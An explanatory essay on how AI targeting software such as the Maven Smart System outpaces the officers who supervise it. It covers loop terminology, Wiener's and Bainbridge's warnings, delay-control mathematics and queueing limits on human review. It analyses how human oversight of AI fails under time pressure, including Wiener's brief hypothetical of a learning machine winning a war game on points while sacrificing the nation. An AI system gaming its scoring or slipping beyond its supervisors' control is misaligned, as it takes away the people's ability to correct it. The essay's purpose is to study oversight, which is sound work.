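# When Machines Outpace the People Who Supervise Them in Military and Security Decisions

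## How people, sensors and AI share military decisions

In modern armed forces, sensors such as radars, satellites and drone cameras collect data, artificial intelligence (AI) software sorts it and suggests what to do, and officers decide whether to act. The software often finishes its part in a fraction of a second, but an officer may need a minute to understand one suggestion, and a headquarters may need hours to agree on a plan. The speed gap is the difference between how fast a machine process runs and how fast the people responsible for it can follow and correct it. It matters because a correction has no effect if it comes after the event. Cyber defence and nuclear warning raise the same problem, but an attack on a single target shows most clearly how people and machines divide the work.

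### One target, from detection to assessment

The kill chain is soldiers' term for the steps from the first sign of a target to the attack on it. In the US Army exercises studied in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), units rehearse finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, narrowing them down to those they may lawfully attack, ranking these, assigning each to a firing unit, and firing. The table sorts this work into six steps and follows one imagined target, a roadside truck that may carry a missile launcher.

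| Step | Sensor | AI system | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A drone's camera films the road | Draws a box around the truck on a screen | Decides where the drone flies |
| Identify | A receiver picks up radio signals from the same spot | Combines the reports and labels the truck a launcher | Compares the label with the picture, then accepts or rejects it |
| Choose | The drone keeps the truck in view | Ranks the truck among other targets and lists aircraft that could reach it | Checks that an attack would be lawful and picks a weapon |
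| Approve | A new picture shows whether anyone has come near | Sends the request and the evidence up the chain of command | Gives or refuses permission, as commander |
| Act | The seeker in the missile's nose finds the truck | Steers the missile | Fires, and may have a short time in which to call off the attack |
| Assess | The drone films the damage | Compares the pictures and drafts a new list of targets | Judges what the missile hit |

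Machines took over much of the detecting because people could not keep up. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Software has also cut the time analysts spend gathering material. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's AI targeting project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering material and 3 percent analyzing it.

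That analysis is harder to speed up, because someone still has to check whether the label is right and what else is near the truck. A mistake here can pass through every later step, as seems to have happened before a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The US military's main software for this chain is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video with computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures. Google worked on the project but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data company, became the main industry partner.

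Maven puts many streams of data on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS, which cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. A yellow box marks each possible target in a satellite or drone picture. In the same program, the user selects a target, compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could strike it, orders the strike and watches the result.

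Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, a program that works with ordinary written language. The first was Anthropic's Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the software rank them by importance. After a strike, the software can go through the damage reports and produce a new list for the next round within minutes. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon has turned to other companies for models.

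The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Much of that growth came during Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

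There is good evidence that Maven makes targeting faster, but less evidence on its accuracy. CSIS holds that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but the figures in its explainer measure output, not errors. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked at early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

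### The Internet of Things on the battlefield

Software of this kind needs a steady supply of data, which increasingly comes from the Internet of Things, meaning networked devices that sense, communicate and act. A thermostat, for example, might measure the temperature, report it to a phone and turn on the heating. *The Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, Swami and West, 2016) described a military form made up of sensors, munitions, weapons, vehicles, robots and wearable equipment for soldiers. These devices would share information and coordinate their actions, often without a person in between.

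The three US Army scientists were looking 20 to 30 years ahead. They summarised a planning meeting where experts thought a million devices per square kilometre was a reasonable figure to study for fighting in a very large city, where an army might also use civilian devices it does not own. That figure is a research assumption and does not describe any present battlefield. The scientists expected human attention and understanding, more than radio capacity, to be the tightest limit on such a network, a point that also holds with far fewer devices. They also concluded that the network would have to manage its own connections almost entirely without human help, because soldiers under fire could not take on the extra work. People would therefore lose sight of some of the processes that determine what information reaches them.

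### Who makes the decision

Maven is a decision-support system, software that finds, ranks or recommends options and leaves the formal decision to a person. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, US commanders similarly distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it.

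How firm that line is depends on what the person does with the recommendation. If an officer approves a whole list without examining it, the software has made the choice, even though the decision is officially the officer's. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon's definitions may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive.

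Writers on the subject usually describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle of sensing and acting.

A person is *in the loop* when the machine needs that person's approval for each action. As US officials describe it, Maven works this way because an officer has to order the strike. The Congressional Research Service (2026) matches this position to what the directive calls semi-autonomous weapons, but the match is loose. The directive requires an operator to select the target or a specific group of targets, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft. The weapon may then control when it fires, so one human decision can cover several shots.

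A person *on the loop* can only watch and interrupt. For example, the Phalanx gun on many warships has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises. Navies accept this because a missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. The directive requires a senior review of autonomous weapons but exempts supervised ones that defend crewed ships and bases against such attacks. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example that does not involve weapons. Pilots of the F/A-18 fighter keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. The flight manual tells them to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely, so in the usual terms they are on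 the loop.

*Out of the loop* means people have no part once the system is running. Israel's Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead, circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on a radar it finds. People choose the area and when to launch, but nobody approves the particular radar.

In July 2026 Just Security, a law and policy forum, complained that people routinely mix up these categories and that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive's earlier version did not require a "human in the loop" and that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, though many people assume US policy requires one. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify what level is appropriate.

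A more basic problem with the labels is that they describe a person's authority, and someone can have the authority to stop a machine without having time to do so. Kahn makes a related objection, warning that merely placing a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, expects faster machines to move people from in the loop to on the loop, and then to leave them "falling off the loop".

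### The decision cycle and its timescales

The loop in these phrases resembles a model that soldiers have used for decades. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and strategist, described decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). In the popular version, the side that completes the cycle faster wins, because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already passed.

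Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that this reading misses most of what Boyd meant. Boyd's full version centres on orientation, in which people use experience, culture and new information to make sense of what they observe. Orientation affects what they look for as well as what they decide. In the case of the truck, observation shows a vehicle of a certain shape. Orientation includes knowing that local farmers drive the same model, which a faster camera would not reveal.

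Critics call Boyd's cycle too simple and doubt that an idea drawn from air combat applies well to insurgencies or nuclear crises. Its defenders reply that Boyd offered an analogy, not a tested theory. The analogy is useful here because it separates the parts of a decision that software speeds up easily from orientation, the part that people find slow. Language models in Maven already help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, so Johnson's claim that AI cannot reliably help with orientation at all now looks too strong. But a commander who receives a machine's interpretation still has to understand it well enough to take responsibility for it.

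The parts of the cycle take very different amounts of time. A computer-vision program can process a picture in milliseconds. An operator needs several seconds to notice a warning, read it and respond, and longer if the warning looks doubtful. If the program takes 20 milliseconds per picture and a person takes 10 seconds to check one carefully, the program processes 500 pictures while the person checks one. A staff needs minutes or hours to compare reports, take legal advice and brief a commander. Governments often need hours to convene ministers and call allies, although a missile warning may leave them only minutes.

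AI has greatly shortened some of the staff work. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran campaign, said in March 2026 that it turns processes that took hours or even days into seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with his statement. His two points are somewhat in tension, because if the preparation takes seconds, the final human decision becomes the slowest part of the process and the pressure to shorten it grows.

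### Wiener and Bainbridge

People worried about being too slow to control their machines before any of these systems existed. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, raised the problem in a lecture in December 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he warned that a machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, and criticism then comes too late to matter. Because human action is slow, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He compared this to a car hitting a wall before its driver can respond to the danger and stop.

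Wiener thought an off switch was not enough, because people also need to know in time that they should use it. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a nerve disease in which the patient's muscles may be sound but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. He had in mind programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day control the button in a "push-button war". They would have to learn from war games, and if the scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival.

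Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, came to the problem from chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors more precisely, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what basis it can assess them. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe an irony in her sense as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

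Bainbridge added reasons that have little to do with the computer's speed. People cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Their skills fade when they stop using them. They also need time to understand what a process is doing, so manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that understanding. She concluded that a person can handle a failure that leaves several minutes to think, but one that unfolds within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She argued that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

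Bainbridge's argument fits military AI only in part. She was writing about decisions that engineers can spell out as rules, whereas a program that recognises launchers has learned from examples. An analyst with a clear picture and enough time can often tell that a single label is wrong, but checking becomes impossible when labels arrive faster than the analyst can look at them. Bainbridge proposed that the computer decide by methods, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. The manager of a chemical plant may accept that loss of efficiency, but a ship's crew with 50 seconds before a missile arrives is much less able to.

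## What it means for people and machines to fall out of step

Whether people can keep control of a machine depends on its speed relative to theirs, not on its speed alone. This is true whether a plant operator has minutes to correct a fault or a ship's crew has only seconds. Anders Sandberg starts from this point in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018): "If everything speeded up equally, there would be no change". Speeding up means that more events of one kind happen between events of another kind, or that an event now comes before one it used to follow. If a radar reports twice as often, its crew has half as long to think about each report and must think twice as fast to give it the same consideration.

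A machine can outpace its supervisor without being fast in absolute terms. Wiener imagined a bottle factory running at full output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

### Speed gaps and synchronisation

People and machines in a joint task are synchronised when each has the information and authority it needs before the moment to act. Whether a speed gap does harm depends on this order of events.

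Two intervals determine whether a supervisor can still correct a machine. The time available runs from the first usable sign of an event to the last moment a decision can still affect it. The supervisor delay is the total time a person or staff needs to notice a problem, understand it, decide and have the correction take effect. Suppose a missile is already flying toward the truck that may carry a missile launcher when a family car pulls up beside the truck. An operator who needs 40 seconds to notice the car, understand what it means and steer the missile away has enough time if the missile is 60 seconds from impact, but not if it is 30 seconds away.

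A wide speed gap does no harm by itself. Sandberg notes that a car's airbag controller decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, too quickly for the driver to take part. The driver doesn't need to, because engineers settled the rule years earlier. Synchronisation can also fail without a speed gap. Suppose the drone's operator sees the family car but has no authority to call off the attack, while the commander, who has the authority, is looking at a picture from two minutes earlier. Both may think and act quickly. Faster software would help only if it brought the new picture to the commander in time.

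### Three ways of losing control

Sandberg describes three ways speed can make people lose control. The simplest is direct loss of control, where whoever steers a system cannot track its state or work out what to do fast enough. Someone who reacts too slowly when steering a boat keeps oversteering, so the boat swings from side to side. An empire loses a province if its army arrives after the rebels have dug in. A faster controller can restore stability, but the problem returns if the system speeds up as well.

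*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "temporal variety" for the capacity to sense and act often enough. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year lacks it and will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater is. The paper divides control into sensing, deciding and intervening, and timing can go wrong in each. A political party may rely on a poll taken before a scandal, a commander under surprise attack may put off choosing because there are so many options, and people who decide correctly may still act at the wrong moment.

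Control can also fail when every part works well but the whole system behaves badly. If someone puts a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, both devices work as designed, yet the sound loops between them and grows into a howl. Delays and costs normally limit loops of this kind. Sandberg worries that faster computing and communication remove those limits, so that a disturbance grows before anyone can step in. An operator who watches only one part may see nothing wrong with it.

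Sandberg calls the remaining form asynchrony, in which the parts of a system cannot coordinate a shared task. It can arise when local processing speeds up but communication does not. For example, a drone unit might find new targets every minute while its headquarters updates the list of protected sites once a day. Sandberg expects such organisations to face pressure to hand authority to the fast local units, which avoids the delay but makes it harder for the centre to keep them working to one plan.

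He also distinguishes two kinds of gap. A "cybernetic gap" lies between computation and control, as when an operator cannot stop a program in time. An "ethical gap" lies between computation and the human world, where people have to decide what the program's goals should be. For example, software could rank a thousand vehicles before a legal adviser had finished considering which kinds of vehicle should be on the list.

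### Malfunctions in a headquarters

Sandberg's categories are broad, covering everything from boats to empires. Alexander Kott, who later helped describe the Internet of Battle Things, drew up a more detailed list for large organisations that make decisions. His *Breakdown of control* (Kott, 2007) uses analogies from engineering to name their malfunctions. *Prediction in Cyber Security* (Roque, 2018) summarises the list, and the table adds an imagined example for each item.

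| Malfunction | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tardy decision | Information arrives too late to use | News that the truck has left comes after the launch |
| Threshold too low or too high | People require too little evidence and decide too often, or require too much and decide too rarely | Officers accept every label above 60 percent confidence |
| Timidity or aggressiveness | The reaction is too weak or too strong | One doubtful warning leads a commander to ground all aircraft |
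| Self-reinforcing error | An action in the wrong direction makes the problem worse | A staff that is behind skips checks, and the mistakes create more work |
| Overload | One part reaches its limit, and further input has no effect | Analysts check 20 labels an hour whether 50 or 500 arrive |
| Cascading collapse | A bad decision in one part spreads to others | A wrong label leads to a wrong weapon and then a wrong damage report |
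| Misallocated authority | The power to decide sits in the wrong place | The drone's operator sees the family car but cannot stop the attack |
| Lack of synchronisation and coordination | Decisions that should fit together do not | Two units attack the same truck and nobody covers the next one |
| Deadlock | Two parts each wait for the other | The lawyer waits for the final list, and the staff will not finish the list without the lawyer |
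| Thrashing and livelock | People stay busy without reaching a decision | The staff rewrites its plan with every new report and never issues it |

Kott was writing about information warfare, so in his account an enemy causes these malfunctions, for instance by flooding a headquarters with false reports. But a headquarters can also overload itself by buying sensors and software that produce more reports than its staff can read.

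Only some of these malfunctions have much to do with speed. Overload and late decisions become more likely when machines get faster and people do not, but a deadlock can last for weeks in an office with no computers. Misallocated authority is a design fault, though it does more harm when there is no time to call someone for permission. One malfunction can also cause another. Overloaded staff may accept weaker evidence to get through the queue, and the resulting bad decisions may look like poor judgment even though overload caused them.

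### A proposed principle of synchronisation

In August 2026, three researchers at the National Defense University, which educates senior US officers, proposed making synchronisation part of military theory. Their paper, *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), deals with attempts to influence what people believe and how they decide. They point out that beliefs, relationships and flows of information keep changing while a headquarters works through Boyd's decision cycle. If the headquarters relies on one early snapshot, it may act on a situation that no longer exists, but if it slows down to stay aligned with events, the opportunity may pass before it decides.

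*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (2026) treats "temporal synchronization", or how closely in time an institution's understanding matches events, as a variable alongside speed, adaptation and learning. The paper calls it a "complementary principle of military decision theory" and suggests giving machines the steps that depend on speed and leaving the decision to people.

The proposal reflects its authors' views, not US doctrine. The essays are entirely conceptual and contain no measure of synchronisation and no case in which a headquarters did better because of it. Much of the idea already appears in Boyd's emphasis on orientation and in Sandberg's remarks on organisations that react more slowly than their problems develop. The proposal is useful because it separates being fast from being up to date. The members of a headquarters may agree perfectly with one another and complete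 their decision cycle before the enemy does, while all relying on a picture that is an hour old.

### Late, wrong, opaque or autonomous

Discussions of military AI often conflate the speed gap with unreliability, opacity and autonomy. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that everything else stops while people think, because a problem purely of speed would then disappear.

Suppose a program correctly recommends a safe road for a convoy, but the advice arrives after the commander has changed the destination. Pausing events until the advice arrived would have solved the problem. If the program instead recommended a mined road a full day before departure, the advice would still be wrong after a pause, although people would have longer to find the error. The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, which Chin and colleagues mention, looks more like the second case. The car's system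 detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path.

In *StreamDecisionBench*, Lin and Wang (2026) measured the two kinds of error separately. They gave language models a stream of changing information and asked for a new decision at each step. In one scenario, software has to pause the recording of a phone call while a customer reads out card details. The application keeps using the last answer until a new one arrives, so they scored the share of time that the answer in use was correct.

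Astra, an OpenAI model, chose correctly 99.9 percent of the time when delay was ignored. When delay was counted, its correct answer was in force only 49.5 percent of the time, averaged over faster and slower streams, mostly because the situation had changed before the answer arrived. For example, if the right answer changes every 10 seconds and a perfect model takes 4 seconds to respond, the answer in use is wrong 40 percent of the time. Jev, a commercial decision model that responds in 0.23 seconds, was right 62.4 percent of the time when delay was ignored and 58.5 percent when it was counted. Its losses came mainly from wrong answers, which were in force about 35 percent of the time.

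These were civilian tasks with a new state every 0.5 to 8 seconds, and the delay came from the machine rather than a supervisor, so little can be inferred from the percentages about a military headquarters. The method could still be useful there, since an investigator can ask whether any bad decision was wrong from the start or right for a situation that had already ended.

Opacity is a separate problem from speed. If nobody can find out why a program put a truck at the top of a list of 50 targets, giving an officer a whole day to review the list won't reveal the reason. Everyone can understand a rule to fire at anything approaching a ship at more than 300 metres a second, but nobody can check each use of it in the fraction of a second before the gun fires. The two problems make each other worse. An officer who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation has to check it some other way, which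 usually takes longer.

Machines can outpace the people who supervise them even when a person approves every decision. An officer who has to approve 60 strikes in an hour has authority over all of them but only a minute to consider each, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not change that. Anisha Mohammed, an Oxford undergraduate, describes this problem in Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) when she writes of military decision-support systems that "Their defining feature is not autonomy, but acceleration." Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, likewise argue that time pressure, the limits of human thinking and opaque software can together sideline people who formally keep their authority. Autonomy, which concerns who makes the decision, does not always involve such time pressure. A naval mine can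 explode under a ship without anyone's approval, but the navy that laid it may have had months to reconsider.

### Why faster machines might squeeze people out

The worry about speed gaps comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. AI and networked sensors make the machine steps in a decision shorter.
2. Human understanding and consultation get shorter too, but much less.
3. The decision needs both.
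4. The time available also shrinks.

If all four hold, organisations will cut or skip some of the human steps, or people will finish them too late. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes the resulting tension, in which armed forces want AI's speed to decide before an adversary does, but direct human control takes that advantage away.

Machine steps are almost certainly getting shorter in data processing, which is the kind of work Admiral Cooper was describing when he spoke of hours and days turning into seconds. But Sandberg points out that signals already travel at close to the speed of light and that large physical objects respond slowly. If an aircraft is half an hour from its target, software that selects it faster does not shorten the flight. It also isn't sensible to decide before there is enough information. Astra's results show that a careful model may itself be the slow part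 of the process.

In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds (2023), a military adviser and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, give reasons to think that human understanding does not speed up to match the machines. In their view, people come to understand a situation partly by doing the planning, and they cite Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. An officer who receives a finished plan from a program has not weighed the alternatives, and so probably knows less about how the plan could go wrong. This is plausible, but they do not measure how much understanding is lost.

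When there is no time to deliberate, people can also use what Sandberg calls "cached" actions, responses they have prepared in advance and can start quickly. A crew that has rehearsed a particular attack may need seconds instead of minutes. Preparation helps only with situations the planners foresaw, so the premise is strongest for unfamiliar ones.

Whether a decision needs a human step depends on the task. An airbag, for example, does not need one at the moment it fires. People can also exercise control at a slower level than the action, much as a constitution changes slowly but constrains laws and policies that change faster. Sandberg says these levels must stay connected, because if the connection breaks, nobody has meaningful control.

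For attacks on people, the premise is partly legal. Stewart and Hinds stress that the duty to obey the law of war falls on individuals and their commanders, who must do everything feasible to verify a target. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) sets out a demanding version of the human step, called "meaningful human deliberation", in which the operator must be able to compare and critically assess the courses of action an AI proposes, with enough time and an awareness of the system's limits. Someone who thinks a machine can sometimes protect lives better without such deliberation will reject the premise for those cases.

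### Where the saved time goes

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the time available also shrinks. Without that claim, the other premises support the opposite conclusion, because people have more time to think if machine steps take less time and the deadline doesn't change.

Suppose the truck will drive off in 60 minutes. The staff used to spend 40 minutes gathering and matching reports, which left 15 minutes for deliberation and 5 for the attack. Software now does that work in 1 minute, so the staff can deliberate for 54. They would have less time to deliberate than before only if the truck were going to leave in under 21 minutes, or if they had to consider several trucks in the same hour. With four trucks, each would get 13.5 minutes.

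Some supporters of military AI expect faster preparation to leave more room for "tactical patience", the practice of deliberately holding back to reduce civilian casualties. Stewart and Hinds answer that this oversimplifies how targeting works, because extra time lets people see more, understand more and develop more options throughout the chain of decisions, not only right before the shot.

Some information also takes a fixed amount of time to gather. Soldiers use the term "pattern of life" for the way civilians and fighters usually move around an area. No software can observe a day's pattern in less than a day. On August 29, 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed 10 civilians. The head of Central Command said there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Stewart and Hinds add that older video would not have helped much, because the Taliban takeover and the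 evacuation had changed how people behaved.

They are right that a minute saved in preparation is not always as useful as a minute of human planning, but the saved minutes can still be useful. In the example of the truck, the staff gets 39 more minutes to watch the road, and a family might come into view in that time. Even if officers understand a machine's plan less well than their own, they have more than three times as long to question it. The Kabul strike is consistent with this, because a staff that finished its other work sooner could have spent longer watching.

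An organisation might not leave the saved time with the people who deliberate. Sandberg observes, in passing and without data, that a labour-saving device frees up time for leisure "or (more commonly) further productive work". In a targeting staff, further productive work is likely to mean more targets. The time available for each target is then the same as before, but the staff reaches its review capacity, the number of cases that the available people can check properly in a given time. A direct test would compare the minutes officers spent on each target before and after their unit started using a system such as Maven.

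Deadlines shrink when an opponent also speeds up. If both sides can find and strike launchers faster, launcher crews on both sides have to move sooner after firing, and neither side keeps much of the time it saved. Sandberg calls such contests "fastest takes all" and warns that speed can then matter more than quality or safety. Missile defence and some cyber attacks fit this description.

An attack on a bridge usually does not need to be rushed, because the bridge will still be there tomorrow. The deadline tends to come from the commander's own plan. Under the planning doctrine that Stewart and Hinds quote, there is little excuse for inadequate planning when there is time and nothing to gain from haste. Mohammed argues that speed is therefore a political choice. She suggests that this choice can become hard to see once an organisation is used to quick, confident recommendations from software,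 because an officer who asks for more time can then look incompetent, even when neither the enemy nor the target requires haste.

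## Late corrections and overloaded reviewers

An officer may need more time to check a machine's work because the trouble grows while the officer reacts, or because there are more cases than the people on duty can check. Simple mathematics shows that in both situations people can cope up to a threshold, beyond which the problem grows without limit.

### A correction that arrives too late

Imagine a drone that, left alone, tilts further toward whichever side it already leans. Its operator has a supervisor delay of 10 seconds, so every correction responds to the tilt of 10 seconds ago. If the operator corrects gently, the tilt grows faster than the correction removes it. If the operator corrects hard, the drone rolls past level to the other side, because the operator keeps correcting the old tilt for 10 seconds after the drone reaches level.

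Suppose the tilt grows at a rate *a*, and each second the operator takes off a share *k* of the tilt seen *T* seconds earlier:

change in tilt per second = *a* × (tilt now) − *k* × (tilt *T* seconds ago)

A value of *k* that steadies the drone exists only if *a* × *T* is below 1. The result is a standard one in control engineering, and Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, derives the exact limit for each strength of correction. If *g* is the correction divided by the growth (*k*/*a*), then *g* must be above 1, since a weaker correction loses to the growth, and *a* × *T* must be below

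arctan(√(*g*² − 1)) / √(*g*² − 1).

This expression is always less than 1 and gets smaller as *g* rises, so a more forceful correction allows less delay. The table shows the expression applied to the drone with its 10-second delay.

| Growth of the tilt per second | Time in which it doubles | *a* × *T* | Corrections per second that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 seconds | 0.2 | 2% to 14% of the tilt last seen |
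| 5% | 14 seconds | 0.5 | 5% to 12.7% |
| 9% | 7.7 seconds | 0.9 | 9% to 10.5% |
| 12% | 5.8 seconds | 1.2 | None |

The limit for this operator is growth of 10 percent a second, which doubles the tilt about every 7 seconds. At rates well below that, the range of corrections that work is already so narrow that a tired or startled person would probably miss it.

The operator's control depends only on *a* × *T*, the product of the tilt's growth rate and the operator's reaction delay. If the tilt grows twice as fast and the operator reacts in half the time, the product stays the same and so does the operator's control. This expresses mathematically Sandberg's remark about everything speeding up equally.

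The condition applies to self-reinforcing errors. A false report that each device passes on to several others may behave this way, and so may alarm between two governments that react to each other's preparations. A wrong label on a truck stays equally wrong until someone corrects it or a missile hits the truck, so the supervisor delay only has to be shorter than the time available. People also don't correct errors in smooth proportion to what they see, so for a headquarters the threshold is a rough guide and shouldn't be expected to predict exactly when control fails.

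### Acting ahead of events

A good supervisor anticipates as well as reacts. Someone who knows a boat eases the rudder before the bow reaches the new heading, because the boat will keep turning for a while. Anticipation is a serious reply to the delay argument, and the mathematics partly supports it.

If the operator responds to how fast the tilt is changing as well as to its size, the limit on *a* × *T* rises from 1 to 2, according to Mirkin's results. With a 10-second delay, the operator could then in principle handle a tilt that doubles every 3.5 seconds.

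Using a model of the process can work better still. In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith proposed a controller that uses such a model to predict what the process would show without the delay, and responds to that prediction. Smith's version fails on most processes whose errors grow by themselves, because the effect of any outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind on the drone, keeps growing. Later engineers designed controllers that can steady these processes however long the delay is, provided the model is exact and the delay is known.

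Those conditions are hard to meet. No model can predict a random gust, and the tilt it causes grows until a delayed correction takes effect. If the tilt grows continuously at 30 percent a second, a tilt of 1 degree reaches about 20 degrees during a 10-second delay. The controller may still recover the drone in theory, but a real drone might already have crashed.

The delay may also differ from the one the supervisor planned for. Mirkin gives a proof that no fixed, ordinary linear controller can tolerate an unplanned delay of 2/*a* or more. For a tilt that grows at 5 percent a second, this limit is 40 seconds, and at 12 percent it is about 17 seconds. Controllers that come near the limit do so by correcting very slowly.

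Forceful corrections can be fragile. In one of Mirkin's examples, a Smith controller handles a process whose errors persist but do not grow. If the controller were designed for a 10-second delay, it could remain stable with about 14 seconds of extra delay at one setting. With a very slightly stronger correction, it could remain stable with fewer than 7 extra seconds, and a delay much shorter than planned could also destabilize it.

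Prediction works best where physics governs events, as with a missile in flight, but an enemy who knows what the staff expects can do something else. A supervisor may also lack a good model of the software, especially if its designers built it to find patterns that people miss. In such cases the delay itself has to shrink, for example through an automatic cut-off that does not wait for a person.

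### Cases that arrive faster than people can check them

A staff that reviews targets more often has a problem of volume. It copes only if its arrival rate, the number of cases that come in each hour, stays below its review capacity. The simplest formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its check:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

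The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that some take longer to check than others, and that the team handles them one at a time in order. Suppose a team can check 60 cases an hour.

| Cases arriving per hour | Spare capacity per hour | Average time until the check is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 6 | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 3 | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 1 | 1 hour |
| 60 or more | None | Grows without limit |

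Going from 54 cases an hour to 59 adds 9 percent to the work and makes the average time six times as long. This happens even though the team can keep up on average, because cases come in bunches. A reviewer who was idle at 9 o'clock can't use that time when 20 cases arrive at 10, and a team with little spare capacity takes a long time to clear each bunch. If 70 cases arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 10 an hour, and after 12 hours the team is two hours behind.

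The average also doesn't show how many cases wait too long. Suppose each case is a truck that will drive away in 15 minutes. In this model, the average time at 54 cases an hour is 10 minutes, but about 22 percent of the checks finish after the truck has left. At 57 cases an hour, 47 percent do.

A heavy load causes delay because cases wait in a queue. If a case waits 19 minutes and the reviewer then needs one minute for it, the supervisor delay is at least 20 minutes.

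A staff can review urgent cases first, such as trucks before bridges. This works well if most cases can wait, but a person or system has to judge urgency, and a mistake may leave an important case at the back of the queue. The staff can also add reviewers, drop less useful cases or shorten each check. Shorter checks keep the queue under control, so commanders may see no delay while the quality of review falls.

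### Five reviewers and 5,000 targets

A cell that keeps five reviewers on duty around the clock would need 15 people working eight-hour shifts and would have 7,200 minutes of review time a day. If software recommends 1,000 targets a day, the reviewers can spend 7.2 minutes on each. At 5,000 a day, they have 86 seconds for each.

Even these figures are generous, because they leave the cell no spare time. If it kept a fifth of its time free for checks that arrive in bunches, each check would get 5.8 minutes at the slower pace and 69 seconds at the faster one.

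The next table uses invented error rates to show how that might affect mistakes. In this example, 5 percent of the software's recommendations are wrong at any pace, and reviewers catch fewer of the wrong ones when they have less time.

| Recommendations per day | Time for each | Wrong recommendations | Share that reviewers catch | Mistakes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 minutes | 5 | 95% | 1 every four days |
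| 1,000 | 7.2 minutes | 50 | 80% | 10 a day |
| 5,000 | 86 seconds | 250 | 40% | 150 a day |

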